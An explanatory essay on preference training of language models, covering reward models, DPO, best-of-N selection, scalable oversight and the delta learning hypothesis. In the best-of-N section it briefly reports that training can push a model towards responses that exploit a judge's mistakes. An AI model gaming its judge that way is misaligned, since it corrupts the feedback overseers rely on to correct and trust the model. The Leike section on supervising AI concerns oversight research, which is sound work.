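# Why judging which of two responses is better can be easier than writing a good one

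## Writing, checking and comparing: three tasks and how models learn from them

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic first train one on a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of this further training relies on comparisons, in which a person or another model reads two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. People who defend the practice usually argue that judging a response is easier than writing one, and that a model can learn how to correct itself from the contrast between a better and a worse response, even when nobody can write the ideal one.

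In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes three training methods that developers now combine. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate demonstrations, which are example responses that someone wrote. Preference tuning trains it on comparisons between responses. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the newest method, trains it on problems where a program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference tuning, got most of the attention after the release of ChatGPT, but it is now one part of a longer process.

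### One prompt, three tasks

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) studied the task of summarizing a Reddit post in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) for a reader who will never see the original. In one of their example posts, a twenty-year-old man writes that he has his first ever date tomorrow, with a girl he met at a festival a few days ago. They will cycle for half an hour to the beach, where it will be too cool to swim. He is nervous and would like tips on what to bring and what to do.

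A person asked to write the summary from scratch has to decide what matters in the post and how to fit it into two sentences.

Someone could instead show the person one finished summary and ask whether it is right. This task is verification, which means deciding whether a single response is correct without comparing it to another. For example, the man's own summary describes him as "terrified" and mentions a first date after three years in a relationship. In the post, he is "a bit scared", and he explains that he had a girlfriend for three years but they never went on dates. A strict checker would object to "terrified". Under the rating guide that Stiennon and colleagues gave their labellers, a summary that contradicted the post even slightly could score at most 5 out of 7 for accuracy.

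Or the person could see two summaries and pick the better one. A model trained only on demonstrations wrote that the man was going to the beach with a girl he had met a few days earlier and was asking what to bring and do. A model also trained on comparisons wrote that this was his first ever date, that they would cycle there, and that he was nervous and excited. A reader who thinks the first date is the point of the post will choose the summary that mentions it.

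A comparison shows which of two summaries is better but not how good either one is, so the label is the same whether both are poor or both are excellent. Verification has the opposite weakness, since a checker who passes both summaries gives no reason to prefer either. Comparing is not always quick. Stiennon and colleagues had their labellers write down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the post, and then mark on a nine-point scale how sure they were that one was better.

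### How a model writes, and what demonstrations do to it

A model writes one token at a time. Given the prompt and the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one, appends it, and repeats until it draws a marker that ends the response or reaches a length limit. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, treat this as a decision process in which the only move is to append a token, so the model cannot remove an early word that turns out badly.

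The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Such products are tiny. A 40-token summary in which every token had a probability of one half would come up about once in a trillion tries. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

log π(y|x) = log π(first token | x) + log π(second token | x, first token) + …

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and π is the model, treated as a rule that assigns probabilities. Machine-learning papers call π the policy.

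After its first round of training, a model continues any text it is given with text that could plausibly follow. Lambert gives one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model completes it with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, online gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects most of this. Developers collect demonstrations and adjust the model's parameters to raise log π(y|x), the log-probability of each demonstrated response y given its prompt x. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes using SFT to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 13,000 prompts and a team of about 40 contractors to write demonstrations.

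SFT rewards a model for resembling the demonstrations, which is not the same as writing well. Stiennon and colleagues list three ways in which the two differ. The objective doesn't distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym. It pushes the model to give some probability to every demonstration, including the bad ones. And during training the model always continues a human's text, whereas in use it continues its own, so small errors can lead to situations that no demonstration covered.

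### Turning comparisons into scores

A comparison records which of two responses someone preferred, but not whether either is good enough to imitate, so developers need a way to turn that preference into something a model can train on. They commonly assume that every response has a hidden score and that people usually, but not always, choose the response with the higher score.

Labellers do disagree, and a useful rule has to allow for that. Stiennon and colleagues give one hard case, picked to show a trade-off, with two summaries of a story about a woman who dreads shopping for a wedding dress. One covers most of her worries but gets a detail wrong, while the other is accurate but leaves out most of the story. Of seven labellers, four chose the broader summary and three the accurate one.

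The Bradley-Terry rule, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons in general, does so with a single formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function r gives the score of a response to prompt x. The sigmoid function, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being picked. The chance that a labeller picks the higher-scoring response is 73% when the scores differ by 1, 88% when they differ by 2, and 95% when they differ by 3. If the vote over the wedding dress reflected the true odds, the two summaries' scores would differ by only about 0.29.

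The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt does not change its predictions. The scores therefore have no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues set one by shifting the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged 0.

A reward model is a model that learns such scores from comparisons. Developers usually take the SFT model, remove the last layer, which produces token probabilities, and put in its place a layer that produces a single number. They then train it to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the labelled pairs:

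reward-model loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ is the rejected one. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 1.31 if it scores the rejected response 1 point higher. Swamy and colleagues point out that this is logistic regression.

Labellers can supply many pairs at once by ranking several responses. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labellers to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. Ranking four responses gives 6 pairs, and ranking nine gives 36.

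In RLHF the reward model then replaces the labellers. The language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Developers subtract a penalty from the score when the language model moves far from its starting point. Without this penalty, the model could start producing responses unlike any the labellers compared, for which the scores are unreliable.

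Training on comparisons seems to add more when quality comes in degrees. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) compared imitation with training on preferences in models of up to 52 billion parameters, measuring accuracy on tests such as picking the better of two summaries. Training on preferences did much better when the responses formed a ranking, but made little difference when they were only labelled pass or fail, for example by whether a piece of code works.

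### Doing without the reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal in one step. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the objective of RLHF, which is a high score with a penalty for drift from the starting model. That objective has a known best solution, in which each response's probability is the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(score/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The number β sets how heavily drift counts.

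The relation also works backwards. Given a starting model π₀ and a trained model π, one can ask for which scores π would be the ideal result, and the answer is

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term comes from the rescaling and would be very expensive to compute. But it is the same for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry rule uses only differences, so it cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

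DPO loss = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ and y⁻ are the chosen and rejected responses, π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model (the reference model), β is the weight on drift, and σ is the sigmoid. The first ratio measures how much more probable the chosen response has become since training began, and the second measures the same for the rejected response.

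When training starts, π and π₀ are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is 0.69, which corresponds to a 50% chance of ranking the two responses correctly. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one. With β at 0.1, the difference inside the sigmoid is about 0.14, the implied chance of a correct ranking rises to 53%, and the loss falls to 0.63. Training has to widen the gap between the two ratios much further to bring the loss near zero.

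DPO needs no separate reward model, and the model being trained does not have to generate responses during training. But this also means that DPO does not produce a separate reward model that can score responses nobody has compared.

### Best-of-N and the generation-discrimination gap

A judge can also improve a model's output without training the model. In best-of-N, the model writes N responses to a prompt, a judge scores them, and the user gets only the top-scoring one. Stiennon and colleagues did this with values of N from 8 to 512. The judge can be anything that can rank responses, including a reward model, a person, or the same model with a different instruction.

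Best-of-N also offers a way to measure judging and writing on the same scale. A model might detect flawed summaries with 80% accuracy and write good ones 60% of the time, but those percentages measure different things, so subtracting one from the other means little. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, instead expressed both abilities as the quality of a response. Writing ability is the average quality of one sample from the model. Judging ability is the quality of the sample that a discriminator, a model that judges responses, picks from N samples from the same model. The difference is called the generation-discrimination gap.

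For their main results, Saunders and colleagues set N at 2. One of their measures of quality was how often people preferred the selected response to a single sample. A judge that picks at random scores 50% on this measure. A perfect judge scores 75%, only 25 percentage points higher, because half the time the response it picks is also the single sample, which counts as a tie.

Besides providing a common scale, the definition tests whether the judge can distinguish between responses to the same question, whereas a plain accuracy figure would also reward noticing that some questions are hard. And because Saunders and colleagues trained one model on both writing and judging, a gap could not arise simply because the judge was a more capable model. Their discriminator did verification rather than comparison. It read one answer at a time and estimated the chance that it had a flaw, and answers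 were then selected by comparing these estimates. They note that they could also have used a reward model trained on preferences.

The measure depends on how varied the samples are. If a model writes nearly the same thing every time, the gap shrinks toward zero even with a perfect judge, because the judge has almost nothing to choose between.

Papers that test verification call this quantity the generation-verification gap. Swamy and colleagues use the term slightly differently, to mean that a problem's rule for telling good responses from bad is simpler than its rule for producing good ones.

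### Three claims that people run together

"Judging is easier than writing" can mean at least three things, and none of them implies the others.

Comparing responses may take people less time and skill than writing them. Rafailov and colleagues say in passing that relative judgments are "often easier to collect than expert demonstrations", but they don't measure this. The amount of information each provides also matters. Saunders and colleagues observe that a person typically spends several minutes on a comparison that yields a single bit of information, while a demonstration supplies a whole text.

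The generation-discrimination gap measures whether a model judges responses better than it writes them. It isn't directly connected to how much effort either task takes a person. A labeller might rank two summaries in seconds while a model ranks them no better than chance. Saunders and colleagues expected a gap on many tasks, much as criticizing a poor story plot is easier than writing a good story. They mostly found one, but they list as a limitation of their approach that evaluation is not always easier than generation.

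A model trained on comparisons may come to write better than the responses it was shown. This claim is about learning, and it could hold even if each comparison took an expert a week. In an early study, Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred the summaries of a comparison-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only on demonstrations, the figure was 43%. For a comparison-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters, it was still about 65% after a correction for the model's longer summaries.

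The test was not quite fair, because the demonstrations were whatever Reddit users had written under their own posts, while the comparisons came from paid, carefully instructed labellers who put in thousands of hours. Stiennon and colleagues say that a fair test would have spent similar labeller time on high-quality demonstrations, but that they could not afford it.

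## The view that judging is easier because writing requires a search

Whether labellers should spend their time comparing responses or writing demonstrations depends partly on why judging would be easier. The usual explanation is that a writer has to find a good response among an enormous number of possible ones, while a judge only has to examine the responses they are given. People who hold this view also draw on the psychology of memory and on statistics.

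### Finding a solution and checking one

Computer scientists often illustrate the difference with a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula has variables that can each be true or false, and a list of clauses such as "A is true, or D is false, or G is true". Solving it means choosing a value for every variable so that every clause holds.

Suppose a formula has 20 true-or-false variables and 80 clauses, each containing at most three variables. Checking whether a given assignment of values satisfies the formula takes at most 240 look-ups, because each clause is read once. Finding a satisfying assignment by trying each one in turn, the naive method from which de Haan's lecture *Subexponential-time complexity and the ETH* (2025) starts, could mean repeating that check for all 2²⁰ (1,048,576) assignments. Doubling the variables and the clauses doubles the work of a check but raises the number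 of assignments to about a trillion.

A cleverer method might avoid most of this work, and the P versus NP problem is about how much it could avoid. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. 3-SAT is in NP, and a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Nobody has proved whether such a method exists.

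Checking a 3-SAT solution is quick whether or not P equals NP. If they differ, no method can find solutions quickly for every formula. If they are equal, finding solutions is also quick in this sense, and the search argument loses its mathematical support. Computers could then efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof was not too long, as Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). Most theorists think P and NP differ, though the two reasons given in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) are not proofs: many people have looked for a fast method and failed, and such a method would solve every problem in NP at once.

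A stronger conjecture about the same puzzle has recently turned out to be false. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that any method for solving 3-SAT needs time of at least 2^(cn) on formulas with n variables, for some constant c above zero. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, and Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's method as a polynomial multiplied by

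2^( O( n log log n / √(log n) ) )

where O stands for "at most a constant times". The exponent grows a little more slowly than n, so theorists no longer think that finding a 3-SAT solution takes exponential time. The method is still far too slow to settle P versus NP. It also gives nothing new for some other problems in NP, such as the Traveling Salesman problem, for which the best methods still take roughly 2^n time.

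The refutation does not affect the 20-variable example. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

A bigger problem for the analogy is that these results concern the worst case. Practical programs solve many large 3-SAT formulas quickly, though not all, and writing a summary may be more like solving the easy ones. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^188 possible 40-token summaries, but training has made nearly all of them so improbable that a model's first attempt is usually fluent and on topic. The remaining search is over what training hasn't settled, such as which detail to put first or whether a step in a proof works.

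A commenter on *Generating vs Recognizing*, a forum post about the same distinction, says that people often feel they are very good at appreciating fiction or music, but find trial and error futile when they try to make some. They need a faster way of producing candidates, which the commenter calls creativity. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) argue informally in *Rubric Curriculum RL* that creative work makes the search harder because the writer has to move away from familiar solutions without losing quality.

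### Recognition and recall

Psychologists have found a similar difference in memory. After studying a list of words, people are usually better at picking out those words when shown them among others (recognition) than at writing them down from memory (recall). One long-standing explanation is that recall requires people to bring candidate words to mind and then recognize the right ones, whereas a recognition test supplies the candidates.

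*Generating vs Recognizing* gives an example from writing. A friend can fairly easily match the parts of an essay to the parts of its outline when given both, but will struggle to reproduce the outline from the essay alone, because many plausible outlines could have led to the same essay.

The memory results are weaker evidence than they look. Raw scores exaggerate the advantage of recognition because a guess between two words is right half the time, while a guess at a word from memory is almost never right. Saunders and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring both writing and judging in terms of response quality. Recognition also relies on having seen the item before, whereas a labeller comparing two answers to a new question has no remembered answer to match them against and must work out which is better.

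### A boundary can be simpler than a distribution

The statistical argument, as Motwani and colleagues state it, is that verifiers can come from a simpler class of functions than generators, so learning one takes fewer examples.

Suppose a response consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to mention a date or whether to open with the conclusion. Good writers favour some combinations over others. To reproduce their habits exactly, a model might have to learn a separate probability for each of the 1,048,576 combinations. To judge a response, it might only need to add up 20 weights, one for each choice. Estimating 20 weights would take far fewer examples than estimating a million probabilities.

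This example makes judging look too easy, because it treats quality as a simple sum. In practice, one choice may be good only in combination with others, and the judge's rule can then become as complicated as the writer's. The example also compares judging with imitating a whole population of writers, which is more than most users want. Someone who knows the 20 weights can write the best possible response by making every choice that has a positive weight and no others, so a simple rule for judging sometimes makes writing simple too. Supervised fine-tuning does try to match the whole distribution of demonstrations, so the argument shows more about the difficulty of imitation than about the difficulty of writing in general. Swamy and colleagues turned a version of this argument into a hypothesis about when preference tuning should help.

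### The argument from Llama 2

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) argued for comparisons in *LLAMA 2*, drawing on their experience of training Meta's Llama 2 models. Many of the team at first preferred demonstrations, because each one carries more information than a comparison. They stopped after collecting 27,540 demonstrations. When they examined 180 examples by hand, they were surprised to find that the fine-tuned model's responses were often competitive with those that annotators had written. They moved more of their effort to comparisons and collected over 1.4 million.

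Touvron and colleagues note that even proficient annotators write very differently from one another. A model trained to imitate them learns the bad demonstrations along with the good ones, as Stiennon and colleagues also noted. Touvron and colleagues think that annotators differ less when they compare responses, so a reward model soon learns to give the worst responses low scores, and training then teaches the model to stop producing them.

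They also argue that the skill of the best annotators limits how well a model that imitates them can write. But annotators can rank two responses that are both better than anything they could write themselves, much as people who can't paint can appreciate and criticize a painting. A model trained on such rankings could therefore learn to write better than its annotators.

Touvron and colleagues offer this as an interpretation of their results, saying that annotators are "arguably" more consistent as judges than as writers. Their results do show that some pairs are much harder to judge than others. On the helpfulness data, their reward model agreed with annotators about 81% of the time when annotators had rated the chosen response significantly better. When annotators had seen a negligible difference or were unsure, it agreed 55% of the time, barely above chance. Annotators also agreed with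 one another more often on the clearer pairs. As a model improves and its worst responses disappear, more of its pairs are likely to be hard to judge.

### Leike's premise for supervising AI

Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, sees the premise as a way to supervise AI systems on tasks that people could not do themselves. In the DeepMind paper *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) assume that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". "Easier" could mean that evaluation takes less labour or fewer insights, or something closer to the formal notions of computational complexity. They proposed training agents as in RLHF, with a reward model and reinforcement learning.

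Leike and colleagues argue in part that an outcome can be much simpler to judge than the steps behind it. Anyone who knows the rules of Go can see who won a game, but working out which moves won it is hard. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. People who give demonstrations have to solve it at least roughly, because they need to know what good play looks like, while people who judge only outcomes can leave it to the agent. Leike and colleagues say this is why learning from demonstrations doesn't usually produce agents far better than humans.

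People who hold this view accept that judging an answer to a yes-or-no question may be as hard as giving one, because with only two possible answers there is almost nothing to search through. They think judging becomes easier than writing again if the user also wants an explanation, since an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce.

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) called the premise "a really general principle" and gave examples from everyday life as well as from P and NP. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can choose between smartphones they could never build. Programmers often miss bugs, but if a model points to a faulty line and an input that makes it fail, they can confirm the bug fairly easily.

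Leike accepted that cryptography provides counterexamples, since encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption. An audience member pointed out that digital signatures fit the premise, because they are very hard to produce without the secret key but anyone can verify them. Leike thought what mattered was whether the premise fails for tasks people care about, and claimed it holds for academic research, including research on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend).

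The range of tasks people can judge reliably doesn't grow as AI improves, so Leike expected RLHF to start failing on harder tasks. He proposed applying the premise repeatedly. People would first train an assistant on a task they can judge unaided, such as pointing out bugs. With its help, they could judge work on a harder task, such as writing a whole code base, and train a model on that task. That model could then help them judge something harder still.

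This works only if people know when to trust each assistant, which Leike described as a core open problem. A programmer can verify every bug that an assistant reports and still not know whether the assistant missed any. By July 2023, OpenAI had announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever to build a trustworthy, human-level AI alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem (AXRP, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023). That plan depends on whether people, with whatever help they have, can tell good alignment research from bad.

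### How a better judge gives a better writer

A model can turn good judgment into better responses through best-of-N, and the arithmetic is simplest when N is 2. Suppose each sample is right with probability p, independently of the other. Both samples are right with probability p², in which case the judge can't go wrong. One is right and one is wrong with probability 2p(1−p), and the judge picks the right one with probability a. If both are wrong, the judge can't help. Adding up the ways to succeed gives

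P(selected response is right) = p² + 2p(1−p)a

If each of two independent samples has a probability p = 0.4 of being right, both are right 16% of the time, only one is right 48% of the time, and both are wrong 36% of the time. A judge who guesses picks the right sample from a mixed pair half the time (a = 0.5), so the chosen sample is right 16% + 24% = 40% of the time, the same as a single sample. A judge with a = 0.8 raises this to 54%, and a perfect judge raises it to 64%.

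| Chance that one sample is right (p) | Guessing judge (a = 0.5) | Good judge (a = 0.8) | Perfect judge (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Subtracting p from the formula leaves the gain from having a judge:

gain = 2p(1−p)(a − ½)

Motwani and colleagues prove a more general version for responses whose quality comes in degrees. The gain equals the average difference in quality between two samples, multiplied by how far the judge's accuracy exceeds chance, where accuracy counts for more on pairs that differ more. If the judge tends to prefer the worse response, the gain is negative. With p = 0.4 and a = 0.3, selection lowers the chance of a right response to 0.30. They warn that this can happen when training pushes a model towards responses that exploit the judge's mistakes.

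They also tried selection on short stories, using two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote N stories for a prompt, compared every pair itself and kept the story that won most often. The selected stories did better than single samples from N = 2 upwards, and the advantage grew with N and was larger for the bigger model. GPT-5.2, a stronger language model, rated the stories, so the result could partly reflect preferences the models share.

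Selection requires extra samples for every prompt, but training can build the improvement into the model. Touvron and colleagues fine-tuned their model on the best-of-N responses their reward model picked. Motwani and colleagues analyse an idealized update in which a response gains probability according to how often the judge prefers it to another sample. They show that for small updates the improvement is proportional to the gain from best-of-2 selection.

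Suppose 40% of responses are right (p = 0.4) and the judge prefers a right response to a wrong one 80% of the time (a = 0.8). A right response then beats a random sample 68% of the time, and a wrong one 38% of the time. If an update multiplies each response's probability by e^(win rate) and rescales the probabilities to add up to one, the share of right responses rises from 0.40 to 0.47. Ten updates raise it to 0.93 if the judge's accuracy stays the same. In practice, judges often become less accurate as the language model changes. Touvron and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly this way, so they collected new comparisons on the latest version before each round of tuning.

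The model also has to produce some good responses already. If p, the chance that a sample is right, is zero, it remains zero after any number of updates, however good the judge. If p is small, finding a right response takes many samples. With N samples and a perfect judge, the chance of success is 1 − (1−p)^N. At p = 0.4, eight samples give a 98% chance. For a 20-variable 3-SAT formula with exactly one solution, a random guess has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right. It takes about 727,000 guesses to have an even chance of finding the solution, even though each guess is easy to check.

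The requirement is less strict when quality comes in degrees. Suppose a response involves 20 independent choices and the model gets each one right half the time. Only about one in a million samples is perfect, so a judge who passes only perfect responses will almost never approve anything. But a judge who can tell which of two responses has more right choices can help immediately, since the average sample has 10 and the better of two averages a little over 11. Training on those judgments makes higher counts more common, and after enough rounds the model may regularly write responses it would almost never have produced at the start. The hope that a Llama 2 model could learn to write better than its annotators depends on this kind of progress, because annotators can't choose a response better than their own until the model has written one.

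## The view that the difference between two responses is what teaches

Best-of-N selection improves a model by finding its better responses, so it needs a judge who can recognize them and a model that sometimes writes them. Some researchers make the stronger claim that a model learns from how the chosen response differs from the rejected one, so it can improve even when both are worse than what it would have written itself. The easiest way to assess this claim is to follow one pair through a step of training.

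### What one pair changes

Suppose a labeller prefers "The capital of Australia is Canberra" to "The capital of Australia is Sydney". Training adjusts a model's parameters in small steps, and the gradient of a quantity is the direction of adjustment that increases it fastest. In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) write the step that DPO takes on a single pair as a difference of two gradients:

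step = C × ( ∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x) )

The first gradient would make the chosen response y⁺ more probable, and DPO subtracts from it the gradient that would make the rejected response y⁻ more probable. C is a positive number that shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair correctly, so a pair that the model already ranks confidently and correctly changes the model very little.

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, and so is its gradient. Both responses open with "The capital of Australia is", and the model predicts each of those words from the same preceding text. The opening therefore contributes the same amount to both gradients, so subtracting one gradient from the other leaves only the last word's contribution.

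To predict that word, the model gives every possible token a number called a logit. It turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. If a token has probability p, the gradient of its log-probability is 1 − p for its own logit and, for every other token's logit, minus that other token's probability. SFT on the Canberra sentence follows this gradient. DPO also subtracts the corresponding gradient for Sydney, which leaves +1 for Canberra, −1 for Sydney and 0 for every other token.

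For example, suppose the model considers only four cities:

| City | Probability before | Logit change from SFT on Canberra | Logit change from preferring Canberra to Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.50 | +0.50 | +1 |
| Sydney | 0.30 | −0.30 | −1 |
| Melbourne | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Perth | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |

If the step is half the size of these changes, SFT raises Canberra's probability to 0.59 and lowers Sydney's to 0.24, while training on the pair raises Canberra's to 0.68 and lowers Sydney's to 0.15. The sizes of these shifts matter less than which logits change, because developers choose the step size separately for each method. SFT lowers every alternative's logit in proportion to its probability, and it also trains the model to repeat the opening words. Training on the pair changes only the logits for Canberra and Sydney, and the words the two responses share have no effect.

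A pair can help even when neither response is right. Suppose the labeller prefers Melbourne to Sydney, perhaps because Melbourne was once the seat of government. Canberra's logit doesn't change, but Sydney loses more probability than Melbourne gains, so Canberra's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.53. SFT on the Melbourne sentence would have lowered it to 0.43. The pair helps because the rejected answer was the more probable mistake. If the labeller had preferred Sydney to Melbourne, Canberra's probability would also have fallen to 0.43.

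The cancellation is exact only up to the first token where the two responses differ. Suppose the sentences are instead "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia". After "Canberra is the capital of", the model might give "Australia" a probability of 0.98, so the push upwards is only 0.02. After "Sydney is the capital of", it might give "Australia" only 0.40, because "New South Wales" is also likely, so the push downwards is 0.60. Because the model uses the same parameters in both places, much of the downward push carries over to the Canberra sentence and makes "Australia" less probable there, even though the judge had no objection to that word.

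Yuan and colleagues prove a result of this kind for responses that differ in one token in the middle. They assume that the model gives the later tokens a higher probability in the chosen response than in the rejected one. Training then raises the probability of the chosen token where the responses differ, lowers the probability of the identical tokens after it, and leaves the tokens before it unchanged. They also trained a small model, GPT-2, to name the sentiment of tweets. The chosen response became more probable when each response was a single word, such as "Positive" or "Negative". It became less probable when both responses continued with "sentiment", and its probability fell further when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement".

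Two free-form responses usually diverge within a few words, so a single pair mixes differences in fact, tone, length and layout. Ideally, over thousands of pairs, the accidental differences average out and the consistent differences between chosen and rejected responses accumulate.

### Two weak responses and a stronger model

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this hope directly. They call the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses the "delta". They hypothesize that preference tuning on some natural pairs makes the model better than the chosen response, even though that response is no better than what the model already writes and SFT on it therefore does nothing or does harm.

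The researchers began with UltraFeedback, a popular collection of paired responses written by language models. They removed every response from a model that ranked near or above Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and trained stronger Llama models on what remained. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks before training. SFT on the chosen responses lowered this to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. The 3B model went from 57.8 to 54.0 with SFT and to 59.0 with DPO. The gains from DPO were small, but training the models to imitate the same chosen responses made them much worse.

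In a second experiment, Geng and colleagues replaced quality with something they could count, the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote 5.9 on average, and they trained it on responses that had fewer:

| Training | Average headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
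| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

No training response had more than three headings, yet the model learned to turn nearly every word into a heading. The last two rows show that DPO alone doesn't cause this, since the number of headings rose sharply only when the chosen response had more headings than the rejected one.

In the third experiment, the chosen responses were the model's own, so none could be better than what it already wrote. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a 3B Llama model answered the same 50,000 prompts, and DPO trained the 8B model to prefer its own answers to the 3B model's. Its average benchmark score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The gain from DPO was small, but scores rose on nearly all the benchmarks.

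Geng and colleagues then tried the idea on a full training recipe, that of Tülu 3, an openly documented model. Its original data contained responses from strong models, including some with more than 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored the responses, at a cost of about $10,000, and the best response to each prompt was paired with a worse one. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model but had Qwen 2.5 3B write every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B every rejected one. Training on these pairs raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data.

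That result is weaker support for the hypothesis than it looks. Qwen 2.5 3B averaged 57.5, about level with the starting model, but scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, where the starting model scored 31.2. Some of the starting model's improvement to 42.6 on MATH could therefore have come from imitating a model that was better at mathematics. A cleaner test used Qwen 2.5 1.5B for the chosen responses and the 0.5B model for the rejected ones. The 1.5B model averaged 45.8, more than 11 points below the starting model, yet training on these pairs still raised the starting model's average to 59.3. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the trained model improved from 76.0 to 79.8, although the model that wrote the chosen responses scored only 66.2.

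To test how large the delta in quality between chosen and rejected responses has to be, the researchers built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, and had GPT-4o grade the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average delta grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. Better chosen responses also helped, but less and less once they matched the quality of the model being trained. DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model gave a larger gain than SFT on responses from the 72B model. However, the starting model had already been through SFT on strong data, so more SFT may have had less to add.

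### Why two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues also prove that this kind of learning works in logistic regression. Each input is a random point in d-dimensional space, and its correct label, yes or no, depends on which side of a flat boundary it falls. A model is an arrow from the origin that labels points yes if they are on the side it faces. Its accuracy depends only on the angle between it and the arrow that labels every point correctly. The model is right half the time at 90 degrees and 80% of the time at 36 degrees.

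Two teachers label every point, and training moves a student towards the stronger teacher's label and away from the weaker teacher's. When the teachers agree on a point, the student doesn't change. On average over all points, the student's vector moves in the direction of the stronger teacher's vector minus the weaker teacher's, with both teachers' vectors scaled to length one.

Each teacher's arrow has a part that lies along the true arrow and a part at right angles to it, which represents the teacher's errors. The stronger teacher has more of the first part. So the difference between the teachers always points partly towards the truth, however bad they both are. It also contains whatever is left of their errors after subtraction. Training improves the student at first if

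(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ × overlap

where α₀, α_c and α_r are the cosines of the angles that the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher make with the true arrow. A cosine of 1 means a perfect model and 0 means guessing. "Overlap" measures how far the leftover errors point the same way as the student's own errors. The left side is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student approaches perfection. The right side is the harm from reinforcing mistakes the student already makes. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, so the overlap is usually small.

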